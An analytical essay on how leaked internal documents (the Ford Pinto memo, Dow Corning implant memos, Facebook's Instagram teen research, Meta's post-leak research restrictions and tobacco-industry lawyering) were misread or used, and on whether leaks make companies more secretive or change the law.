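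The law professor Gary Schwartz published the best-known correction, "The Myth of the Ford Pinto Case", in the Rutgers Law Review in 1991. He explained what the memo covered and examined how dangerous the car was. In 1975 and 1976, Pintos were 1.9% of the cars on American roads and were involved in 1.9% of fatal accidents with fire. Their overall death rate was about the same as that of several rival small cars and lower than that of the Volkswagen Beetle or the Toyota Corolla. For deaths from fire after a rear-end crash, the Pinto was somewhat worse than other cars in its class. Schwartz thought the finding of legal liability was reasonable but rejected the picture of a uniquely deadly firetrap.

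Mother Jones gave 500 as a conservative estimate of Pinto deaths and said the total could be 900. NHTSA's later investigation found 27 deaths in rear-end crashes with fire between 1970 and mid-1977, and it did not establish how many of those people would have survived the impact. NHTSA may have missed some cases, but it would have had to miss more than nine in ten for the magazine's lower figure to be right.

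### The better evidence against Ford

The tank was still unsafe, and Ford's crash tests are far more relevant evidence than the memo, though less well known. According to Mother Jones, Ford ran eleven tests before production at an average of 31 mph, and only three cars kept their tanks intact, each with a protective change that Ford left out of the production model. *1978* describes a standard Pinto that Ford drove backwards into a concrete wall at 21 mph soon after the launch. The filler pipe came out, a bolt punctured the tank and both doors jammed. Ford's engineers estimated that a plastic shield against such punctures would cost 22 cents a car. These findings support a more serious charge than the famous table does, because they concern the Pinto itself, rear impacts and a fix that Ford had considered.

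Rival cars had similar weaknesses. When the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety ran larger cars into the backs of parked 1973 models at just under 40 mph, both a Pinto and a Chevrolet Vega leaked fuel. The Pinto leaked more than a quart a minute, and the Vega's shock absorber bracket had pierced its tank. A fair reading of the record would have raised questions about small cars generally as well as about Ford.

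The response concentrated on Ford. In 1974, NHTSA had received a petition about Pinto fires, based on three deaths and four serious injuries, but found too little evidence to investigate. After the article, the consumer advocate Ralph Nader held a press conference with its writer, the magazine supplied a coupon for readers to post to the agency, and NHTSA opened an investigation at once. The pressure grew in February 1978, when a California jury awarded $125 million in punitive damages, though the judge cut them to $3.5 million. The agency then chose unusually severe test conditions. *Ford Pinto*, an online history, recounts that staff filled the tanks with petrol instead of the usual non-flammable fluid and switched on the striking car's headlights to provide an ignition source. Two 1972 Pintos caught fire.

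Ford recalled 1.5 million cars in June 1978 and fitted longer filler pipes and plastic shields. The recall cost about $20 million after taxes, or some $13 a car, which is hard to call ruinous. According to the Center for Auto Safety, six more people died in Pinto fires in the weeks before the parts arrived. Indiana prosecuted Ford for homicide over three of those deaths, and a jury acquitted the company in 1980. The law professor Richard Epstein described a steady buildup of hostile publicity before the trial, which Ford got moved to a town fifty miles away.

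So the memo caused far more alarm than the evidence justified, and the most direct result was a cheap repair to a real weakness in one model. The article can't have produced the general rule on rear-end fuel leaks, which applied to cars built from September 1976, almost a year before the article appeared. NHTSA's first evaluation credited that rule with saving 400 lives a year, but a later one found fewer fires and no effect on deaths.

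### Breast implants and the burden of proof

In 1980 a Dow Corning salesman complained in a memo that the company had shipped a questionable batch of breast implants, and wrote that the decision ranked with the Pinto's gas tank. His memo was among the documents that became public after a lawsuit in San Francisco. In December 1991 a jury there awarded $7.3 million to Mariann Hopkins, who blamed her silicone implants for her connective tissue disease.

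The timing mattered because the FDA was already reviewing silicone implants when the verdict and the memos came out. The implants had been on sale since the early 1960s, before American law required makers of medical devices to prove their products safe, and the FDA did not demand that proof until 1991. That November its outside advisers found the companies' data inadequate but recommended keeping implants available while studies continued. After the verdict and the memos, the FDA's commissioner, David Kessler, asked surgeons in January 1992 to stop using silicone implants. In April the agency restricted them to women in clinical studies, with priority for those having breast reconstruction after cancer surgery.

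In Dow Corning's internal memos, salesmen reported in the 1970s that gel was seeping through the shells of sample implants and making them greasy. In 1977 a marketing employee recalled assuring surgeons, "with crossed fingers", that the company was studying the problem. The memos are good evidence that Dow Corning sold a leaky product without knowing what the leaks did to the body. They contain no finding that silicone causes connective tissue disease, but many people took the company's carelessness as proof that it does.

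Litigation over breast implants grew much faster than the scientific evidence. In 1994 manufacturers agreed to a $4.25 billion settlement, and more than 400,000 women registered claims. That year, researchers at the Mayo Clinic published a comparison of 749 women with implants and about twice as many without, and found no increase in connective tissue disease. The settlement failed because there were too many claims, and Dow Corning filed for bankruptcy in May 1995. Suppliers grew so nervous about selling materials for implants of any kind that Congress passed a law in 1998 to protect them.

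By 1999 the Institute of Medicine, which advises the US government on health, had reviewed all the published research and found no convincing evidence that silicone implants caused systemic (body-wide) disease. A 1996 survey of almost 400,000 women in health professions had found connective tissue disease about 24% more common among those with implants. But the women had reported their own diagnoses, many of them after the publicity began, so the alarm may have affected the results.

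The FDA let silicone breast implants back on the general market in November 2006, more than fourteen years after restricting them. Marcia Angell, then an editor at the New England Journal of Medicine, had argued in 1996 that the courts decided implant cases before there was enough evidence. Critics of litigation still cite the case to make this argument. Overlawyered's *Posts Tagged ‘product liability’* lists the Institute of Medicine's study and Angell's work alongside material on lawsuits over vaccines.

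Kessler replied, reasonably, that the law required manufacturers to show that implants were safe and did not require him to show that they were dangerous. After almost thirty years of sales, the manufacturers had not done so. Some of the injuries were also real. Implants rupture, scar tissue tightens around them, and surgeons have to operate again. The Mayo researchers later followed the same 749 women for complications and found that almost a quarter had needed further surgery. The Institute of Medicine considered these local problems the main safety concern. Regulators have since linked implants with textured shells to a rare lymphoma, and in 2019 the manufacturer Allergan withdrew its textured models worldwide.

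That makes the restriction much easier to defend than the mass litigation. But the FDA's own advisers had proposed a milder course two months before Kessler's request, and Britain's health authorities left silicone implants on sale. A strong warning about rupture and repeat surgery, along with mandatory long-term studies, would have fit the 1992 evidence better. Women heard instead that the government had taken implants off the market, and many reasonably concluded that it knew the implants caused disease.

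### What the Instagram slides measured

In September 2021 the Wall Street Journal used Frances Haugen's documents to report what Facebook knew about Instagram and teenagers. One slide from 2019 had the headline "We make body image issues worse for one in three teen girls". Many people have since repeated this as a finding about all teenage girls, or at least all those on Instagram.

Facebook's *Instagram Teen Annotated Research Deck 1*, the version the company released with its own comments, explains how the survey worked. Users aged 13 and over answered yes or no to whether they had gone through each of six difficult experiences, drawn at random from a list, in the past 30 days. The questions did not ask whether the experiences had happened on Instagram. People who said yes to at least one then got follow-up questions about a single problem, including whether Instagram had made it better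 or worse or had no effect.

The "one in three" figure therefore covers only girls who had already reported a problem with body image. If half of all girls had reported one, the same answers would imply about one in six overall. *What Our Research Really Says About Teen Well-Being and Instagram* (Raychoudhury, 2021), the reply by Facebook's head of research, reports that 22% of these girls said Instagram made them feel better about their body image and 45.5% said it had no effect, which leaves 32.5% who felt worse.

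Fewer than 150 teenage girls in six countries answered the question, so the famous headline is based on fewer than 50 girls. A random sample of 150 would have a margin of error of about seven or eight percentage points. This sample was not random, and Facebook's researchers had not adjusted it for who chose to respond, so the true uncertainty is larger.

The Journal's reporters did include the restriction. They described the slide as summarising research on girls "who experience the issues", but the phrase is easy to miss and hardly anyone repeated it. As with the Pinto, the first account was more careful than later ones.

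Other quotations rested on even narrower samples. The statement that teenagers blamed Instagram for rising anxiety and depression came from focus groups with 40 teenagers whom the researchers had chosen because they were struggling. The Journal also reported that among teenagers with suicidal thoughts, 13% of British users and 6% of American users traced those thoughts to Instagram. Raychoudhury replied that this was about 1% of everyone surveyed, or some 26 of 2,605 teenagers. Both figures can be correct, because the Journal gave a share of the teenagers with suicidal thoughts and Facebook gave a share of all the teenagers surveyed. Each choice suited the side that made it, though even 1% of Instagram's teenage users would be a great many children.

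### Facebook's corrections and their limits

Facebook published the annotated slides on 29 September 2021, the day before its head of safety was due to testify in the Senate. Some comments are useful, such as a warning that one chart's shortened axis exaggerates how severe people's problems were. Others read oddly because Facebook disowns its own staff's description of their work two years after they presented it. On slides where the researchers set out their objectives, Facebook says the research was designed for something else, and it calls the causal wording of the famous headline "myopic".

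Facebook was right that the survey could not show what Instagram causes, because teenagers were guessing at the cause of their own feelings and nobody compared them with similar teenagers who did not use the app. But Raychoudhury then used the same answers, which can't establish benefit either, to argue that Instagram helps. She stressed that on 11 of 12 issues, girls who had the problem were more likely to say Instagram made it better than worse. On loneliness, 51% said better and 13% said worse. She also claimed that teenagers were "roughly 3 times" more likely to say that Instagram made them feel better about their lives than worse, but the American numbers in her reply's footnote are 346 and 137, a ratio of about two and a half.

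Engadget's *Facebook publishes slides on how Instagram affects teen mental health* describes a less famous slide that would have made a fairer headline. One in five teenagers said Instagram made them feel worse about themselves, with British girls the most negative. This figure came from the larger survey of 2,605 teenagers and was not limited to those who had first reported a problem with body image. It reflects only teenagers' opinions of the app's effect, but it is substantial, and it is consistent with Facebook's own version, that eight in ten American teenagers felt better or no different.

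Campaigners think people judge the company too leniently when they focus on one percentage. *Research on Instagram and Teens Summaries from the Facebook Files*, by Fairplay, a group that opposes marketing to children, highlights slides on the combined effect of different parts of the app. Users compare themselves with idealised bodies, feel pressure to look perfect and then see more of the same in their feeds. Facebook's researchers concluded that the platform made this "downward spiral" worse, and thought social comparison was a bigger problem on Instagram than on rival apps. Researchers can identify such a process through interviews without knowing how common it is.

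### What later research says about teenagers

Independent researchers have not settled the question the slides raised. In 2019 Amy Orben and Andrew Przybylski analysed surveys of more than 350,000 American and British adolescents and found that digital technology use explained at most 0.4% of the differences in their well-being. In a 2023 review for the US government, the National Academies of Sciences concluded that the evidence did not show social media changing adolescents' health across the whole population. The social psychologist Jonathan Haidt argued in *The Anxious Generation* (2024) that smartphones and social media had caused an epidemic of mental illness. The psychologist Candice Odgers replied in *Nature* that the science did not support him, and that troubled teenagers may use social media more because they are troubled.

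Haidt's side can reasonably reply that an average over all screens and both sexes can hide a larger effect of social media on girls. It can also argue that surveys of individuals miss harm to a group, since a girl who leaves Instagram while all her friends stay may become lonelier. Luca Braghieri, Ro'ee Levy and Alexey Makarin (2022) partly avoided this problem by using the fact that Facebook, in its early years, opened to American colleges one at a time. They found that students' mental health worsened after it arrived on their campus. But the study covered only college students, and Facebook was a much simpler site then.

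Studies that follow the same children over time have produced conflicting results. In 2025, researchers tracking nearly 12,000 American children reported that when a child's social media use rose, depressive symptoms tended to rise the following year, but a rise in symptoms was not followed by heavier use. A study of 25,000 pupils in Greater Manchester, published in early 2026, found no sign that heavier use led to more anxiety or depression a year later. Most experiments involve adults. In one large trial, people who gave up Instagram for six weeks before the 2020 US election improved on a measure of emotional health by about 0.04 standard deviations, which is tiny compared with the ordinary differences between people.

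I don't think the evidence justifies dismissing either side, because the average effect can be small even if a minority is seriously harmed.

A later internal study points in that direction. Deccan Chronicle's *Instagram Shows More ‘Eating Disorder Adjacent’ Content to Vulnerable Teens* reports that Meta (Facebook's name since October 2021) found that teenagers who often felt bad about their bodies saw more posts about bodies and dieting than other teenagers did. The paediatrician Jenny Radesky took this as support for the idea that the app profiles vulnerable teenagers and feeds them harmful material. The unhappiness could also come first, if teenagers who already feel bad linger on such posts and the feed then shows them more, though a company could still choose not to let the feed respond that way.

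This evidence supports neither the claim that Instagram harms a third of girls nor the claim that it is harmless. The US Surgeon General's 2023 advisory was fairly close to that position, acknowledging, as Accountable Tech's *Scary Feeds* notes, benefits for some young people alongside growing evidence of harm. The Surgeon General's later call for warning labels went further, since teenagers whom the app helps would see the same warning as those it hurts.

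### Telling a misread document from a well-read one

Readers could have avoided much of the misreading in these cases by checking the published material. The heading above Ford's figures named the rollover test, and the Journal's sentence limited the Instagram finding to girls who already had a problem. Before deciding what a number proves about a company, a careful reader checks what the writers counted, out of how many, when they wrote the document and for whom. A memo from 1973 could not have influenced a design from 1970, and a slide written for colleagues may leave out caveats that everyone in the room knew.

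Evidence about a company's conduct is hard to keep apart from evidence about harm. The Dow Corning memos supported an accusation of carelessness, and the sensible response was to demand the missing studies. The tobacco papers could support a stronger accusation because doctors had already established, independently of the companies, that smoking killed people. An internal document can show what a company knew or failed to find out, but evidence of whether its product hurts people usually has to come from elsewhere, such as crash records or a study with a comparison group.

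Kuran and Sunstein wanted governments to put risk regulation through peer review and to run a public website with reliable information about risks. Either measure might have helped with the Pinto, whose best-known correction appeared fourteen years after the article. Facebook answered the Journal within about two weeks, with details that only it could supply, but persuaded few of its critics. It would have been in a stronger position if it had published the survey, with the sample sizes, in 2019. But the leak also gave its managers a reason to discourage researchers from writing sentences like "we make body image issues worse", which could embarrass the company if they got out.

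## The view that leaks teach companies secrecy: Meta and the tobacco lawyers

No law required Facebook to ask teenage girls about body image in 2019. If its researchers had never asked, Haugen would have had no slide to copy and the company would have had much less to explain to the Senate. People who think leaks teach secrecy worry that managers who see this will try to know less about their products' harms, or at least write less down and show it to fewer people. The engineers who could fix a product may then know little more about its dangers than outsiders do. The argument applies to accurate leaks as much as to misread ones.

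### When it pays not to know

A small model makes the incentive easier to see. The numbers are illustrative and don't come from any real company. Suppose that a study of a product's risks is worth b to the company, perhaps because it helps engineers fix a fault before customers leave. Publishing the findings costs s in bad press, lost sales and lawsuits. Keeping them private costs nothing unless they leak, which happens with probability p and costs l, so the expected cost of concealment is p × l. The company will choose the cheaper of publishing and concealing. It therefore runs the study only if

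b > min(s, p × l)

The table sets b at 5 and l at 20.

| Chance of a leak (p) | Cost of publishing (s) | Expected cost of concealing (p × l) | What the company does | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 4 or 7 | 2 | Studies and conceals | 3 |
| 0.4 | 4 | 8 | Studies and publishes | 1 |
| 0.4 | 7 | 8 | Does not study | 0 |

When leaks are unlikely, the company studies the risk and keeps the findings to itself. When leaks are likely and publishing would do the company little harm, it publishes, as supporters of leaks hope. But if publishing would hurt the company more than the study is worth to it, the higher chance of a leak leads it to stop the research. Whether leaks produce openness therefore depends partly on what happens to companies that publish voluntarily.

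A leak can also make a company less willing to publish its research. Facebook's managers watched readers turn a figure about girls with body image problems into a claim about all girls, and could reasonably expect readers to do the same with the next survey if the company published it. In August 2026 a senior Meta data analyst told a Tennessee jury that the company should not release its user research, because a famous leak had shown him that it would be "misinterpreted and misrepresented", according to Law360's *Meta Should Keep Research Internal, Data Whiz Tells Jury*.

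The company can also let fewer people open the file. If that cuts the chance of a leak from 0.4 to 0.2, the expected loss from concealing the study drops to 4, and the study is again worth doing in secret. Milder wording has a similar effect because it makes any leak less damaging. Internal secrecy can therefore allow some research to continue, though fewer colleagues will learn from it.

The model assumes that every study finds harm. If the company instead thinks a study has probability q of finding harm, and reassuring results cost it nothing, it compares b with q × min(s, p × l). In the last row of the table, it would run the study if q was below 5/7, or about 71%. It drops the studies most likely to find harm, so a company could run a great many safety studies and still avoid the important ones.

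### What changed at Meta

Silberling's *Meta suppressed children’s safety research, four whistleblowers claim* (2025) reports an allegation that Meta changed its policy on sensitive research six weeks after Haugen's leak. The policy covered politics, children, gender, race and harassment. AFP's *Former Meta researchers testify company buried child safety studies* (2025) describes internal documents that advised researchers to "be mindful" in framing studies and to avoid terms such as "illegal". *Blackburn Leads Bipartisan Colleagues in Demanding Answers from Meta*, a press release from Senator Marsha Blackburn's office, says a "Social Issues Protocol" required extra review of research on subjects including suicide, eating disorders and bullying.

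A letter from Senator Blackburn's office quotes one instruction barring researchers from asking teenagers questions that "might lead them to discuss things like dieting or body image concerns". Those topics closely match the subject of the most damaging slide.

On 9 September 2025 two former Meta researchers, Jason Sattizahn and Cayce Savage, testified under oath to a Senate subcommittee that Blackburn chaired. They were among six current and former employees who had sent disclosures to Congress and two federal regulators, according to Whistleblower Aid (2025), which represents the six. It says that one of them felt uneasy about avoiding research likely to produce evidence of harm to children and was told to "swallow that ick".

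Sattizahn (2025), who worked at Meta from 2018 to 2024, describes in *Written Statement of Jason Sattizahn* how researchers on sensitive subjects had to get a company lawyer's approval for their plans, data and reports at every stage. By his account, Meta ruled out topics, questions and methods, stopped studies already under way, softened findings and had recordings and notes destroyed. It also locked down internal discussion groups, which made it nearly impossible to share data with other teams. The lockdown is the easiest of these changes to explain as a defence against leaks, since Haugen had gathered research by teams she didn't belong to.

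Sattizahn's examples come mostly from virtual reality (VR), in which people wear headsets and meet as animated figures. In one study, 44% of Meta's VR users reported some harm in the previous three weeks, ranging from rudeness to sexual advances. The harm caused anxiety or stress for 47% of the women and 23% of the men. Sattizahn says Meta then removed questions about psychological harm from his research because it considered the answers too risky to have. If so, Meta dropped one line of questions but kept the rest of the research.

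Savage led research on children's safety in VR. In Rev's transcript, *Meta Whistleblower Hearing*, she says that a lawyer told her what she could and could not study, and that Meta would not let her measure how many children experienced particular harms. The company's technology chief had approved more than $1 million for her project to establish users' real ages, but Meta cancelled the project without explanation. Savage inferred that only Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, could have overruled that approval.

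She also gave the most direct evidence that the leak had caused the restrictions. She said the company told researchers that the new censorship was for their own protection, so that they wouldn't be part of any future leaks. Her account is more useful than the six-week gap alone because it includes the reason the company gave its staff.

### Meta's denial, and what the witnesses could know

Meta denied the allegations. Its spokeswoman Dani Lever called them a "predetermined and false narrative" built on cherry-picked examples, AFP reported. The senators sent Sattizahn written questions about more of the company's replies, and his answers appear in *Questions for the Record for Jason Sattizahn* (2025). Meta said that its lawyers never edited results and that it had approved almost 180 studies of safety and well-being in VR since 2022.

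Sattizahn didn't dispute the number of studies, but he said that the six whistleblowers had carried out many of them and that lawyers had shaped the designs to avoid collecting data on harm. He also said lawyers had reviewed and edited the results in nearly every report he published after the leak. The whistleblowers had not claimed that Meta had stopped studying VR safety, so the total of 180 studies does not refute their claims.

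They also disagreed about a study in Germany. Sattizahn testified that it found strangers demanding sex acts and nude photographs from underage children, and that Meta ordered the researchers to erase the evidence. The company said privacy law requires it to delete information collected from children under 13 without a parent's verified consent. Sattizahn answered that the researchers had not interviewed the child, had recorded nothing that could identify the child, and had the mother's consent. Outsiders can't judge who was right without the interview records that Sattizahn says Meta ordered erased.

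Sworn testimony is good evidence of what happened to the witnesses' own projects. Sattizahn worked at Meta before and after the leak, so he could also compare the two periods. Neither witness could say how many studies lawyers had stopped across the company. The six supplied thousands of pages but chose which ones, so the material has the same weakness as the Instagram slides. Researchers whose studies easily passed review had little reason to contact Whistleblower Aid. Sattizahn may also have had a grievance. Senator Chuck Grassley told the hearing that Meta fired Sattizahn six months after he raised concerns about children's privacy.

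A full list of research proposals from before and after the leak, with the lawyers' decision on each, would resolve most of these doubts, but only Meta could compile it.

### Four documents before three courts

Some independent evidence came from the District of Columbia's October 2023 lawsuit against Meta. Meta handed over four documents containing messages between its researchers, then took them back, claiming they contained privileged legal advice. MLex's *DC AG says Meta whistleblower supports motion for finding of no privilege* (2025) reports that the District argued for their return and supported its motion with the transcript of the Senate hearing.

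Judge Yvonne Williams of the D.C. Superior Court read the messages privately and described them in an October 2025 order, *District of Columbia v. Meta Platforms, Inc*. In two of them, researchers relayed lawyers' advice to remove passages showing that Meta knew teenagers were developmentally vulnerable, because government investigators could use those passages. A third was about the lawyers' efforts to block or redesign research on teenagers' mental health. The fourth concerned advice on a presentation to executives about harmful content.

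Williams applied the crime-fraud exception, which removes privilege from legal advice that furthers a crime, fraud or similar misconduct. She found probable cause to believe that Meta had used its lawyers to obscure its liability while other lawsuits over teenagers' mental health were under way, but stressed that she had not decided whether it had done so. Meta disagreed with the ruling and said that "no research findings were deleted or destroyed", according to Engadget's *Meta lawyers tried to block internal research showing teen harm, judge rules*.

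In January 2026 two California courts considered the same four documents and upheld the privilege. *An Attorney-Client Communication Advising Spoliation is Not Privileged* (Berman, 2026) explains the federal court's reasoning. In the first two documents, staff had discussed changing a study proposal but left its language as it was. The executives' slides did change, but Meta had kept the earlier versions. The court let Meta keep the legal advice private as long as it handed over the research as it stood before and after the lawyers' comments. In May the same court refused another attempt by the states to get the messages about the slides, but ordered Meta to produce additional versions of the slides (*Judge rejects bid to pierce Meta privilege claims in social media MDL*, Daily Journal, 2026).

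The other California ruling, from a state court in Los Angeles, has wider consequences for research. According to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Brief Amici Curiae of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States* (2026), it held that legal advice on the direction of future research and whether to publish the findings is privileged unless someone destroys evidence or conceals it in litigation. The Chamber, a business lobby, had asked the District's appeals court to overturn Williams's order. The court declined in July 2026, but only because it saw no "clear and indisputable error", according to the Chamber's *Case Updates* (2026).

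The courts differed on whether the advice was misconduct, but they all accepted that Meta's lawyers had advised researchers on the content of their work. Meta did not dispute that the messages were accurate. The lawyers' advice is hard to reconcile with Meta's statement that lawyers never edit results, unless "edit" excludes changes that lawyers suggest and researchers make.

The Chamber makes a fair case for some legal review. It argues in its brief that lawyers stop employees from presenting their own speculation as the company's conclusion, and it cites a guide for corporate lawyers called *Ten Steps to Avoid Creating the Internal Document from Hell*. A lawyer could have made the Instagram slide more accurate by changing "one in three teen girls" to "one in three of the girls who reported a body image problem". But a lawyer whose job is to reduce liability has little reason to correct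 a slide that makes the product look better than it is.

The dates suggest that the leak was not the only cause. The messages run from November 2022 to July 2023, after the federal lawsuits had begun. The new research policy dates from about a year earlier. The leak therefore better explains the policy, while the lawsuits better explain the advice in these messages. The two causes overlap, though, because many of the lawsuits drew on Haugen's disclosures.

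The California compromise has a large gap for anyone worried about lost knowledge. Comparing earlier and later versions of a report can show how lawyers toned it down. But if lawyers stop a study before it begins, the company may have a proposal to hand over and no results. If researchers have learned not to propose such studies, it will have nothing to hand over.

### The tobacco lawyers

Cigarette companies put lawyers in charge of science long before social media existed. They paid outside scientists for research and told the public that the projects were chosen through a proper review. *Lawyer control of the tobacco industry's external research program* found that lawyers helped choose the projects and that scientific merit played little role. The industry used the results to gain good publicity, to draw attention away from the dangers of smoking, and to influence policymakers, sometimes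 covertly.

Involving lawyers also let the companies argue that scientific papers were legal work and therefore privileged. The tactic failed in Minnesota, but only after years of litigation by a state government with far more resources than an individual smoker.

A company can exert this kind of control without studying less, by spending generously on projects that are unlikely to find harm. The model leaves out this option. The number of projects and the budget would look healthy, so to detect the control, an outsider would have to examine the questions the scientists had asked.

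A company can also destroy documents it already has. In 2001 Rolah McCabe, an Australian woman with lung cancer, sued the local branch of British American Tobacco in the state of Victoria. In March 2002 the trial judge, Geoffrey Eames, found that the company had destroyed thousands of documents under what it called a document retention policy, to keep them from people who might sue. He concluded that she could no longer have a fair trial and threw out the company's defence. A jury then awarded her A$700,000.

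McCabe died in October 2002, and that December Victoria's Court of Appeal overturned the judgment and ordered a new trial. It held that courts could penalise a company for destroying documents before a lawsuit began only if the destruction amounted to contempt of court or an attempt to pervert the course of justice. The first ruling therefore doesn't settle what the company did. The reversal also showed companies how freely they could clear their files before anyone sued. In 2006 Victoria made it a crime to destroy documents to keep them out of a future case that is reasonably likely. That law protects existing records but doesn't require companies to create any.

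### Did the secrecy come first?

The main reply to this view is that the companies were already secretive. Tobacco lawyers were controlling research decades before Merrell Williams's leak. Facebook had kept its 2019 survey of teenagers private for two years when Haugen released it. AFP reported that as early as 2017, an employee estimated that 80% to 90% of users in some of the company's VR rooms were underage, and warned that this was the kind of thing that "eventually makes headlines".

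Savage's own account doesn't fit the simplest version of this view well. Meta bought its VR business in 2014 but, she testified, did not hire anyone to study whether its VR software was safe for children until 2022, after the leak. Meta also kept studying body image. Its internal finding that unhappy teenagers saw more posts about bodies and dieting came later than Haugen's documents.

Meta also still publishes some research. A large experiment it ran with academics, in which people gave up Instagram before the 2020 election, was published in 2025. But the researchers had collected the data before the leak, so the study is better evidence of Meta's willingness to publish than of what the company has chosen to study since.

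Researchers do seem to have lost some of their freedom inside the company. Senator Amy Klobuchar recalled at the hearing that Haugen had praised Facebook's researchers in 2021 for boldly asking real questions. Tech Defused reports that Brian Boland, a former Facebook executive, has also said that internal research teams once worked with relative freedom and no longer appear to. Facebook was already keeping the answers to uncomfortable questions from the public before the leak, though it let its researchers ask them. If the witnesses are right, it has since limited the questions as well and kept more of the answers from its own staff.

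Meta's record on continuing to study the risk is therefore mixed. There is fairly strong evidence that the company narrowed its research questions and tightened access to the research, but not that it stopped studying the risk. The leak probably contributed to these restrictions, though lawsuits would have given Meta a similar motive even if Haugen had stayed silent.

### Did the 2026 verdicts reduce research elsewhere?

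In March 2026, juries in New Mexico and Los Angeles found against Meta after hearing evidence from its internal research. Days later, Vanian (2026) wrote in *Meta's court losses spell potential trouble for AI research, consumer safety* that such research could become a liability for the company that paid for it. The National CIO Review's *Meta's Court Losses Put AI Governance Under New Pressure* describes how surveys that Meta had commissioned to understand its users showed jurors what the company knew. Other companies could easily conclude that they are safer without such surveys.

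There is no well-documented case so far of a company cutting research because of the verdicts. Tech Defused mentions technology companies that have cut safety research teams and restricted outside academics, but it treats the cuts as part of a broader shift in the industry rather than a result of the trials. The lack of a known case is only weak reassurance, because companies also cut research to save money, and a manager who wanted to leave less evidence for future juries would have good reason not to say so.

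The verdicts also gave companies a reason to study more. A lawyer quoted in Bloomberg Government's *Social Media Verdicts Spur Online Product Safety Reassessments* (2026) expected companies to reassess the safety of their platforms and make sure they understood them. A company can be negligent for failing to look for a danger it should have looked for, so ignorance is not a complete defence. In the model's last row, avoiding the study cost nothing. If avoiding it instead added 3 to the company's expected legal costs, the company would run the study, because it would lose 3 by staying ignorant and only 2 by studying and publishing.

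Screening research can also bring legal trouble. In August 2026 a Tennessee jury heard a former researcher accuse Meta of unethically suppressing research, as Yuan reported in *Former researcher accuses Meta of suppressing findings, Tennessee jury hears* (2026). The same jury also heard Meta's analyst defend keeping research internal.

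## The view that leaks change little: law after the Facebook Files

According to AIWI, Frances Haugen said in 2022 that Meta had made few meaningful changes to its policies despite the hearings and investigations that followed her leak. By then she had testified to legislators in Washington, London, Brussels and Paris, and had been President Biden's guest at the State of the Union address. Her leak probably had a better chance than any other of changing the law quickly.

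People who think leaks change little give two reasons. The first is that public alarm lasts for months but a contested law takes years, so companies can wait. The second is that leaked documents often confirm what attentive people already believed, so legislators who had failed to act on that belief have no new reason to start.

### How attention runs out

In "Up and Down with Ecology", a 1972 essay on the American environmental movement, the economist Anthony Downs described a five-stage "issue-attention cycle" in which public interest in a problem rises and then fades. In the first stage, experts worry about a problem that few other people notice. In the second, a dramatic event alarms the public, and politicians promise to solve the problem. In the third, people learn what a solution would cost and what they would have to give up. In the fourth, they get discouraged or bored and lose interest.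 In the fifth, the problem gets only occasional attention, while a newer one has reached the second stage.

Downs thought this happened to problems that hurt a minority, arise from arrangements that benefit many people or a powerful few, and have no lasting entertainment value. Social media fits the first two conditions well. Most teenagers do not report serious harm from Instagram, and they and their parents use apps like it every day.

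But Downs argued that the agencies and programmes governments set up during the alarm usually outlast it, and that the problem gets more attention afterwards than it did before. He also expected the environment to hold public interest longer than most issues, partly because campaigners could blame a small group of rich and powerful villains, as campaigners against Facebook also can.

Early support for the claim about information came from Evelyn Douek, then a lecturer at Harvard Law School, in comments the school published in October 2021. She said that anyone who had followed the debate over the previous five or ten years "wouldn't be totally shocked" by the harms in the leaked papers. For her, the new part was that the findings came from Facebook's own researchers and that the papers showed employees telling each other the company was not doing what it said in public.

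That second remark matters because proof of what a company knew may be most of a lawyer's case that the company deceived its customers. The same proof is of limited use to a senator who already thinks the company behaves badly but can't find the votes for a bill. As this would suggest, the Facebook papers did more in court than in Congress.

### From Haugen's phone to the Senate

Haugen had worked at Facebook for almost two years when she left in May 2021. She had led a civic misinformation team, which the company dissolved after the 2020 presidential election. Before leaving, she used her phone to photograph thousands of pages on her computer screen, many of them from an internal network that most employees could read. AIWI says a lawyer from Whistleblower Aid helped her obtain federal whistleblower protection and plan the release. She gave the documents to the Wall Street Journal, Congress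 and the Securities and Exchange Commission, where her lawyers filed at least eight complaints.

The Journal published its first article on 13 September 2021 and its article on Instagram and teenage girls the next day. Nick Clegg, Facebook's head of global affairs, replied on 18 September that the paper had mischaracterised the company's work. On 27 September Facebook paused its plan for a version of Instagram for children under 13. Haugen revealed her name on television on 3 October and testified to a Senate subcommittee two days later. Company spokespeople pointed out that she had not attended high-level meetings and was discussing subjects she had not worked on. Mark Zuckerberg wrote that several of the claims made no sense.

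Later that month, nearly twenty news outlets began publishing stories based on the same documents, and on 28 October Facebook renamed itself Meta. A senior executive later told staff that one measure of the new name's success was that it had received more coverage than the leak. The episode is a clear example of the attention cycle Downs described.

The pause on the children's app was the quickest result, and it didn't require a law. Douek used it as evidence that public shaming can restrain a company, though she didn't think shaming would be enough without regulators.

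### Congress and the Kids Online Safety Act

By 8 December 2021 the Senate subcommittee had also questioned executives from Snap, TikTok and YouTube, and Adam Mosseri, the head of Instagram. In February 2022 its two leaders, the Democrat Richard Blumenthal and the Republican Marsha Blackburn, introduced the Kids Online Safety Act (KOSA). Its central rule, a "duty of care", would require platforms to take reasonable care in designing features to prevent specified harms to minors, such as eating disorders and depression. The bill owes much to the leak. The same senators had run the Haugen hearing a few months earlier, and the harms they listed closely match the subjects of the leaked slides.

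| Date | What happened to KOSA |
|---|---|
| February 2022 | Blumenthal and Blackburn introduce it |
| July 2022 | A Senate committee approves it, but it lapses at the end of the year |
| May 2023 | The senators reintroduce it |
| July 2024 | The full Senate passes it, 91 to 3, but the House does not vote on it |
| May 2025 | The senators reintroduce it again |
| June 2026 | The House passes its own package without the duty of care |
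| August 2026 | A Senate committee approves the Senate version unanimously |

The House passed its package by 267 votes to 117 (Stanciuc, 2026, *US House passes kids online safety package, setting up a Senate fight*). Blumenthal had already called the House's revised bill "dead in the Senate" (MediaPost, 2026, *House Lawmakers Revise Kids Safety Bill*), and several other senators called the package "toothless" (Law360, *Senate Version Of Kids' Online Safety Legislation Clears Panel*). When the Senate committee voted on 5 August, the two chambers still had to settle their differences (Hagen, 2026, *Senate panel approves Blumenthal's Kids Online Safety Act*). If they don't agree on a version by early January 2027, when this Congress ends, the legislation will lapse like the earlier versions.

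Almost five years after Haugen's testimony, KOSA was still a bill. Fading attention is an unlikely explanation, because the Senate had passed the bill by 91 to 3 and the committee vote in 2026 was unanimous. The bill got stuck at what Downs called the third stage, over the drawbacks of the solution. Critics of the duty of care, including civil liberties groups, fear that platforms would protect themselves by removing lawful material that some teenagers need, such as advice for gay and transgender teenagers. Supporters answer that the duty covers design rather than speech, but the two are difficult to separate when the design is a feed that chooses which posts a teenager sees.

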